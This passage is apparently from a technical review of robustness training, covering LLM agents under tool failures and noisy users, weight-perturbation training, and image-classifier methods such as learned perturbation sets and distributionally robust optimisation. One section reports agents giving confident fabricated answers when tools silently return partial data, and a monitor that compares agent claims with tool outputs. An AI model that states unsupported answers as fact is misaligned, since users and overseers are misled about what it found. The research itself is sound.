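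Part of the gain may come from preserving the model's existing ability to recover from errors. Before any tool training, the model lost 23.7 points to execution errors, about the same as after training on altered examples. Training on clean examples made it better at ordinary calls but worse at recovering from errors, probably because the first call in those examples never fails. The effect was much stronger in a model trained to imitate clean examples instead of by reinforcement learning, which recovered from only 2% of execution errors. Training on altered examples still helped overall, since accuracy after errors was 4 points higher than before any tool training.

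Zhou and colleagues report that their method closed about 27% of the gap caused by execution errors. This is a share of the whole gap, not of the attainable gain. Measuring the latter would require training another copy of the agent on execution errors. *PALADIN* (2025) created data for this kind of training by inserting seven classes of tool failure into recorded tasks and having GPT-5 write suitable recoveries, which produced more than 50,000 examples.

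For misleading descriptions, the study does include all three of the copies needed. The ordinary model got 18.8% of these tasks right (B). A copy trained on altered text and extra tools got 23.0% (G), and a copy that also trained on misleading descriptions got 30.3% (T). The share of the attainable gain is

(23.0 − 18.8) / (30.3 − 18.8) = 37%

The last two copies trained on equal amounts of data for the same number of steps. The 4.2-point gain from the other disturbances has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.8 points, so the share could be anywhere from 14% to 59% even if the other difference were known exactly. The held-out test was also partly familiar, because extra tools and misleading descriptions both require the agent to choose between tools that look alike, so practice with one should help with the other.

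### Failures that retrying cannot fix

Retrying makes sense after a brief timeout, but when credentials are invalid, the agent should usually ask the user for new ones. AgentRobustBench gives full credit for repeating the correct call in both cases. Some of the models' apparent failures after credential errors may therefore be sensible behaviour, and some of the improvement from training may be over-invariance, in which the agent retries whatever the error means. Most of the average accuracy gain from altered examples remains when credential errors are excluded (8.4 points instead of 8.9).

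Retrying can also do harm. If a payment tool charges the customer and then times out, a second call may charge them again. If a service stays down, further calls only waste time. When Zhou and colleagues made the timeout recur up to three times, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They don't report how the more persistent model did on this test.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) separates failures that call for a retry from those that call for a different tool and those that leave no way to finish the task. An agent that always retries would do well only on the first group. This design tests whether the agent changes its response when the type of failure changes, much as contrast sets test whether a model changes its answer when the text changes.

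Failures that produce no error message are the hardest to notice. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine types of fault. Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%. The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When a tool refused access, agents tended to admit failure, but when it returned only part of the data, they gave a confident wrong answer in up to 38% of runs.

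A habit of retrying helps little when data is missing, because the agent has no sign that anything went wrong. Checking results helps more. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the agent's claims with the tools' outputs and told the agent what to correct. Correct recoveries rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Agents that worked without written reasoning gave confident wrong answers more often, by 8.3 percentage points. The monitor works while the agent is in use, so these results don't show that training would teach an agent to check results, but they suggest that training data should include silent faults.

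Other silent changes should not change the answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a flight database that starts returning its fields in a different order. A reliable agent still finds the right departure time. Training on reordered fields would teach the agent to give the same answer despite the change, while training on missing fields would teach it to notice a problem. An agent trained only on reordered fields might learn to accept any result that looks roughly right.

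### Mixing clean and noisy episodes

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents on entire conversations with noisy users and tools. Their method, NoisyAgent, has a language model make the simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded. The same model alters some tool results by adding errors, misleading information or unnecessary detail, or by removing data. The goal of each task stays the same.

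Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent attempts each task 64 times, at first without any noise.
2. The researchers add noise to some of the attempts and compare success rates with and without it.
3. When the gap for a given kind of noise falls below 5 percentage points, they make that noise more severe and apply it to more attempts.
4. Noisy attempts never exceed half of the total.

The method also changes how the agent learns from each attempt. Reinforcement learning of this kind scores an attempt by comparing its reward r with the average μ over a group of attempts at the same task, then dividing by the group's standard deviation σ:

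A = (r − μ) / σ

NoisyAgent computes this score separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the agent succeeds in 24 of 32 clean attempts and 8 of 32 noisy ones. If all the attempts were scored as one group, every success would score 1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, a success scores 0.58 and a failure −1.73 in clean attempts, compared with 1.73 and −0.58 in noisy ones. Separate scoring therefore rewards success more and penalizes failure less when the attempt is noisy.

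Chen and colleagues tested several versions of the method on food-delivery tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows average success rates.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every episode | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Mixed episodes, fixed noise level | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Mixed episodes, rising noise level | 21.50% | 22.25% |

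Training with noise in every episode gave almost no benefit, even on the noisy test. An agent that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. Keeping at least half of the episodes clean accounted for most of the improvement, as it may have done in Rusak and colleagues' work on images. Gradually increasing the noise added only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

Across all six groups of tasks, NoisyAgent improved the 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate by 3.8 points on noisy tests and 1.3 points on clean tests, compared with the same training without noise. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.7 and 1.8 points. So roughly a third of the improvement on noisy tests also appeared on clean ones, and may reflect a better agent in general.

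The test noise closely resembled the training noise. The noisy tests came from AgentNoiseBench, which several of the same researchers helped build, and which includes all seven kinds of noise used in training. Different language models generated the noise for training and for testing, so the agent could not simply memorise particular disturbances. Even so, the results show the effect of targeted training more than transfer to new kinds of noise. The benchmark does include two kinds of user noise absent from training (changes of topic and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge), but the reported scores don't separate them from the rest.

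A better test would use naturally occurring faults instead of injected ones. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes one such benchmark, MCP-Atlas, which runs tasks on live servers with real rate limits and mismatched data formats. This is like testing an image classifier on newly collected photographs.

NoisyAgent also seems to have taught a different habit from the more persistent tool calling that Zhou and colleagues credit for their gains. On noisy retail tasks, the agent trained with noise made 11.4 tool calls per episode, compared with 13.7 after training without noise, and wrote replies about twice as long. Chen and colleagues interpret this as fewer unnecessary calls and clearer communication, and they credit their gains to more economical calling. Both explanations may be right, since the tasks and the noise were different, but a developer can't assume that noise in general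 teaches an agent to persist.

### Perturbing the agent itself

All of these methods disturb what the agent reads. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) instead disturbs the agent's internal numerical values during training, to protect it from changes that companies make before deployment to save computation. *Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and *pruning* removes some of its weights or internal channels. After ordinary training, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 57.0% of online shopping tasks, but only 2.3% after pruning removed a fifth of the channels in its feed-forward layers, which transform each token's representation separately.

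During training, the method multiplies the value h of each of these channels by a random factor near 1:

h′ = (1 + ξ)h, with ξ drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ

Equal noise in every channel can ruin training because a few channels matter far more than others. The method therefore gives each channel its own noise level:

σ = ρ · m · S^(−α/2)

Here S estimates how much the training objective changes when that channel changes, and m estimates how fast the agent is improving. The constant ρ sets the overall noise strength, and α sets how much the method reduces noise in sensitive channels. If α is 1, a channel with 100 times the usual S gets a tenth of the usual noise. The product σ²S is then the same for every channel, so no single channel accounts for most of the disruption.

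This method is a compromise because it adds the least noise where the agent is most sensitive, while Bishop's formula implies that noise reduces sensitivity most where the noise is strongest. Wang, Li and colleagues found that raising α too far weakened the protection, because the agent then trained with almost no noise in the important channels.

The table gives success rates on the shopping tasks, averaged over three training runs. The third column uses harmful perturbations found by gradient search instead of random ones.

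| Change at test | No perturbation | Equal random noise | Harmful perturbations | Noise adjusted to sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 50.6% | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| Random noise in channels | 18.7% | 17.9% | 15.2% | 30.1% |
| Pruning of 20% of channels | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 12.4% |
| Pruning of 40% of single weights | 42.0% | 34.3% | 29.5% | 50.2% |
| 6-bit weights | 45.2% | 39.8% | 34.9% | 55.7% |

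Equal random noise did not help, even against random noise. The adjusted noise helped against every change in the table, including pruning and quantization, which were not part of the training. With 6-bit weights, the agent lost 4.3 points instead of 11.8. But with 4-bit weights, success fell below 10% for every method.

Quantization is a meaningful shift for a company that needs a cheaper model, so this is a useful example of transfer from artificial noise. The researchers ran similar tests in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and their method was again generally more robust. In both settings they changed only the agent and did not test it with failing tools, misleading descriptions or unclear requests. An agent that keeps working with less precise weights may still treat a tool's output as complete when half of the data is missing.

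## What is gained by modelling the expected shift, and what does it cost?

Modelling the expected shift usually protects a classifier from it far better than generic training does. In one study of street signs and house numbers, it raised accuracy by 13 to 40 percentage points on seven shifts, while norm-ball adversarial training raised it by at most 6 points and often lowered it. But engineers need examples of the shift or reliable knowledge of it, and errors in the model of the shift reduce the benefit. Training for the shift can also lower accuracy on ordinary data, with no benefit in return if the shift never occurs.

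### Learning how conditions change an image

Engineers can write down a formula for rotating a photograph, but not for making it snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, learn such changes from two collections of images, for example road signs in clear weather and road signs in snow. The images need no labels, and the two collections need not show the same signs. A generative network learns to separate what an image shows from the conditions it shows it in, and then redraws the same content under other conditions:

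x′ = G(x, δ)

Here x is the clear image and δ is a short list of numbers that selects a change to it, such as light or heavy snow. All the versions of x that the generator can produce form a *learned perturbation set*. For ImageNet photographs, δ has eight values, whereas a norm ball allows separate changes to all 150,528 values in the image.

The training objective has the same form as in adversarial training:

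min over f of E[ max over δ of ℓ(f(G(x, δ)), y) ]

If G(x, δ) is x + δ, with a limit on the size of δ, this is ordinary norm-ball training. With a learned generator, training goes as follows:

1. Train the generator on unlabelled images from both conditions.
2. Take a batch of labelled images from the original condition.
3. Choose settings of δ. Robey and colleagues try several random settings, the most harmful of several random settings, and a gradient search for harmful ones.
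4. Redraw the images with those settings and keep the old labels.
5. Update the classifier on the redrawn and original images together.

The table gives accuracy under the new conditions. The house numbers and the first two sets of road signs are photographs that the researchers sorted by brightness or contrast.

| Change at test | Ordinary | Norm ball | Random settings | Worst of several | Gradient search |
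|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter house numbers | 30.5% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| House numbers with more contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
| Brighter road signs | 40.3% | 34.7% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| Road signs with more contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| Road signs in snow | 52.0% | 53.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Road signs in haze | 57.2% | 50.9% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
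| Road signs in rain | 62.6% | 62.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Norm-ball training lowered accuracy on four of the seven shifts. Choosing settings at random worked about as well overall as searching for harmful ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from the generator rather than the search. In a separate test on brighter house numbers, lengthening the gradient search from one step to five lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 75.6%.

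The generator can also help in conditions worse than those it was trained on. Robey and colleagues trained one on images of road signs in clear weather and mild snow, then tested classifiers in heavier snow. In the heaviest snow, the model-based classifier scored 70.7%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training and 61.8% for norm-ball training, even though the other two classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled images of mild snow. In snow only slightly heavier than the training snow, it beat ordinary training by 1.5 percentage points.

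### When the generator is wrong

A poor generator gives little protection against the shift. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one generator at different stages of its training and trained a classifier with each. The earliest copy produced random noise, and the classifier trained with it did no better than an ordinary one. Accuracy under the shift rose as the generator improved.

Reusing a generator trained on other images takes less work but gives lower accuracy. The researchers trained a generator on ImageNet photographs and artificially snowy versions of them, then used it to train a road-sign classifier. With random settings, accuracy in snow rose from 52.0% to 62.2%, about 45% of the gain from a generator trained on snowy road signs. Engineers can also apply two generators in turn to prepare a classifier for a combination of changes. For house numbers that were both brighter and lower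 in contrast, this raised accuracy from 13.6% to 49.9%, although neither generator had been trained on images with both changes.

The results on ImageNet-C are harder to interpret. Robey and colleagues trained generators on ten classes and classifiers on fifty others. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 31.1% in snow and from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog. AugMix, which needs no examples of fog, reached 29.1% in fog, but it scored about 1% or less on snow, contrast and brightness, which is worse than guessing among fifty classes. AugMix helped on ImageNet-C in Mintun and colleagues' tests, so something probably went wrong with this comparison, and the large advantages of Robey and colleagues' method over AugMix deserve little weight.

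Generated images helped in Siedel and colleagues' experiments even though the images did not model a shift, so some of a generator's benefit may come from more varied training data. A fair test of modelling the shift would train the comparison classifier on the same number of generated images, without the shift.

### Naming what will change

Sometimes engineers have no images from the new conditions but know roughly what will vary. *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs only a list of attributes, such as an object's size and material, and a function that can alter them. During training, the method searches for attribute values that make the new image differ from the original in its attributes and in the classifier's internal features, while keeping its label.

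On handwritten digits, the attributes were rotation, position and size. The classifier trained on ordinary digits, and the test digits had random changes to all three attributes. Accuracy was 21.9% with ordinary training, about 23% with each of two methods that search for pixel changes, and 41.4% with attribute-guided training. Using a perturbation set learned from examples of the changes gave 39.4%. Adding more altered digits to the training data raised the attribute-guided score to 51.1%.

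Most of that gain came from one attribute, position. On digits that had only moved, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 53.0%. On digits that had only rotated, it rose from 84.4% to 84.9%, while one of the pixel-based methods reached 87.4%. Listing an attribute evidently does not ensure that training will help with it.

In another test, the classifier had to identify the colour of a single block when the block's material and position came in unfamiliar combinations. Attribute-guided training scored 69.5%, the better pixel-based method 65.5% and ordinary training 59.9%. When Gokhale and colleagues pushed the generator too hard towards unfamiliar images, it sometimes drew several blocks of different colours. The label still gave only one colour, so training on such images teaches the classifier wrong answers.

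The same study reports better results on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, but the altering function in that experiment only added blur and Gaussian noise, so it did not model most of the corruptions. This is close to ordinary noise augmentation, and two of the four groups of test corruptions are noise and blur. At the highest severity, average accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.3%, with gains of 20 points on noise, 7 on weather and 5 on blur, and none on digital damage such as compression.

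### Accuracy and proof

A perturbation set also lets researchers check more than a sample of changed images. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) connect a generator to a classifier to form one network whose input is the generator's setting z. A verification program tries to prove that every z within a chosen radius gives the right class. It replaces the network's curved functions with straight-line bounds, which are easier to reason about. If the bounds allow an error that the real network would not make, the program tightens them around that point and tries again.

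The researchers compared four ways of training a small classifier to recognise handwritten digits. The shift was shear, which slants a digit sideways. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training environments. The last column gives the share of 500 correctly classified digits for which the program proved that no setting within a radius of 0.1 would change the answer.

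| Training | Ordinary digits | Generated slanted digits | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 37.0% |
| Norm-ball adversarial training | 97.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Random settings of a shear generator | 97.2% | 96.5% | 86.6% |

Only the last method used knowledge of the shift. If that method counts as the targeted training, norm-ball training achieved 32% of the attainable gain in accuracy and invariant risk minimisation achieved 29%. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.7 points.

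The two middle methods had almost the same accuracy on slanted digits, but the program could prove twice as many digits robust after norm-ball training. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against using accuracy in place of verified robustness. A classifier can get most sampled settings right and still have errors close to many of the images. The gap may partly reflect how easily the program can analyse each network, because failing to prove robustness within the time limit does not show that an error exists. At a radius of 0.05, the two methods were almost equal, at about 91%.

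These proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so if it draws slanted digits badly, they give little assurance about real ones. Verification programs of this kind also handled only small networks when Wu and colleagues wrote. They add that collecting images of a new shift can be expensive, for instance if someone has to photograph the same street at different times of day.

### The worst nearby distribution

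Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) describes a shift as a change in the whole distribution instead of a change to each image. It minimises the loss under the worst distribution Q in some neighbourhood of the training distribution:

min over f of max over Q near P_train of E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from Q

A common choice of neighbourhood uses an *f-divergence*, a measure of how unevenly Q reweights the training distribution. The adversary can make some examples more common and others rarer, within a limit. Although this neighbourhood contains many shifts, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for classification, training against this adversary mostly leads back to the classifier that best fits the training distribution.

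Suppose the adversary can at most double the weight of any example. It will double the weight of the examples the classifier gets wrong, so a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time has a worst-case error of 20%, and one that is wrong 15% of the time has a worst-case error of 30%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless both worst-case errors have reached 100%. Optimising for the worst case therefore picks the same classifier as ordinary training.

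In practice, classifiers train on a smoother loss than the error rate. Hu and colleagues show that DRO then acts like ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives extra weight to examples the classifier gets badly wrong. Many of these examples may be outliers or mislabelled.

This neighbourhood is too broad, since the adversary can pick out any set of hard examples, even unrelated ones. It can also miss the real shift. For example, reweighting photographs taken in clear weather cannot produce one with snow in it.

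Hu and colleagues' remedy is to have someone sort the training data into groups, such as the place or season in which each photograph was taken. The adversary may change how common each group is, but not the mix of examples within a group. Suppose 90% of the photographs come from summer and 10% from winter, and consider two classifiers:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in summer | 2% | 8% |
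| Error in winter | 50% | 8% |
| Ordinary error | 6.8% | 8% |
| Worst case, doubling any example | 13.6% | 16% |
| Worst case, doubling winter | 11.6% | 8% |

Only the grouped version prefers B, which is the better choice if winter photographs become more common. For one common divergence and a fairly small neighbourhood of size η, Hu and colleagues give the grouped worst case as

worst-case error = ordinary error + √η · (standard deviation of the error across groups)

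Classifier A's error has a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the two seasons. Doubling the share of winter corresponds to η = 1/9, so the formula gives 6.8 + 14.4/3, or 11.6%, as in the table.

Hu and colleagues tested this on twelve combinations of dataset and grouping, using simple linear classifiers. DRO without groups had a lower grouped worst-case error than ordinary training in only two of them. DRO with groups lowered it in eleven, but raised the ordinary error in eleven as well. Some of the results with data grouped by class are:

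| Dataset | Ordinary error, before and after grouped DRO | Worst-case error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Income records | 15.3% → 18.7% | 30.4% → 19.1% |
| Letters | 14.3% → 19.3% | 36.6% → 22.5% |
| Blood donors | 22.4% → 33.4% | 62.3% → 36.7% |
| Phishing websites | 6.1% → 6.0% | 7.6% → 6.5% |
| Satellite images | 25.2% → 32.2% | 39.5% → 39.6% |

On the blood-donor data, the classifier's error rate is 11 points higher if the class proportions don't change. On the satellite images, it loses 7 points with no improvement, even in the worst case it was trained for. The test also used the same groups and neighbourhood size as the training, so these results apply to engineers who guess the shift correctly.

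### Adding structure to the neighbourhood

Later methods try to rely less on having the correct groups. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* assumes only that the groups depend on simple features, such as background or lighting, without specifying which ones. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) keeps the known groups but also lets the distribution within each one change slightly. Giving the adversary more freedom can require more data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) prove that distributional robustness sometimes makes learning converge more slowly as the training set grows.

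STAR, a method that Darzi and Marx (2025), in *Structured Robustness for Distribution Shifts*, propose, addresses the problem of missing snow. Someone lists transformations that should leave the label unchanged, and the adversary first applies one to the training data and then reweights the result:

min over f of max over t of max over Q near t(P_train) of E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

If t rotates digits, for example, the adversary can turn every digit by 20 degrees and then make the hardest ones more common. The transformation covers the large, expected change, and the reweighting covers smaller differences that nobody listed. Without any transformations, STAR is standard DRO. Darzi and Marx report better results than their baselines on synthetic data and images, and they calculate how many extra training examples the adversary's freedom requires. The transformations still have to be chosen correctly,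 because turning a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, and a classifier trained on such digits with their old labels would be over-invariant.

The adversary can also go beyond reweighting by moving the training examples. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization* (2025) trains a function that turns each example into a more harmful one, and penalizes it for how far it moves the distribution. The method needs no list of transformations and can produce images that were not in the training set. But if engineers measure the distance in pixels, it has the same weakness as a norm ball.

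*Projected Displacement* changes how to measure that distance. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, score a change by how far it moves an image towards training images of other classes:

PD(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(δ · u, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖)

Here x̃ is a training image with a different label, and u is the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. A score of 1 means the change covers half the distance to x̃. If x̃ is 100 units away, a change of 30 units straight towards it scores 0.6, while a change of the same size at a right angle or in the opposite direction scores 0. Unlike the distance in a norm ball, the score depends on the direction of the change and on the starting image.

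In one example, the researchers altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, keeping the largest change to any pixel value the same. A change that turned the picture into another class scored 3.16, well above motion blur (1.30), Gaussian noise (0.82) and a change in colour saturation (0.38), though the harmless blur also exceeded 1. Severe weather tends to score highly too, which Muthukumar and colleagues attribute to the loss of information in the image. Training a classifier only on low-scoring changes might therefore leave out heavy snow.

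The researchers have so far used the measure to test classifiers and left training to future work. The practical version relies on a sample of images from each class, because the exact version would require knowing the right label of every possible image. The measure can help engineers avoid training a classifier to ignore changes that matter, but it contains no information about deployment, so they still have to find out which harmless changes to expect.

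### Comparing 19 methods

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on three kinds of shift to see whether any one method worked best on all of them. The methods included different architectures, standard and learned augmentation, pretraining, and training penalties meant to produce features that stay reliable after a shift. The first kind of shift was a *spurious correlation*, in which two attributes occur together in training but not in the test, for example when most hearts in the training data are red. The second was *low-data drift*, in which some values of an attribute are rare in training, and the third was *unseen data shift*, in which some values never appear in training.

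Learned augmentation was the most consistent method against spurious correlations. It used CycleGAN, an image generator that can change one attribute without changing the others. Turning red hearts blue while keeping the label "heart" makes colour useless for predicting shape. This is a more precise version of adding noise only to the spurious feature, and both methods require knowing which feature is spurious.

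When some values were rare in the training data, pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent method, and CycleGAN helped less. When values were missing altogether, the two most consistent methods were pretraining and ImageNet's standard augmentation, which makes simple changes such as random crops. A generator is less useful in that case because it can't learn what a hospital's images look like if none of them are in its training data.

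Wiles and colleagues also found that the best method varied between datasets and between attributes of the same dataset, and they found no easy way to choose one in advance. An engineer with a small labelled sample from the new conditions can at least use it to compare methods.
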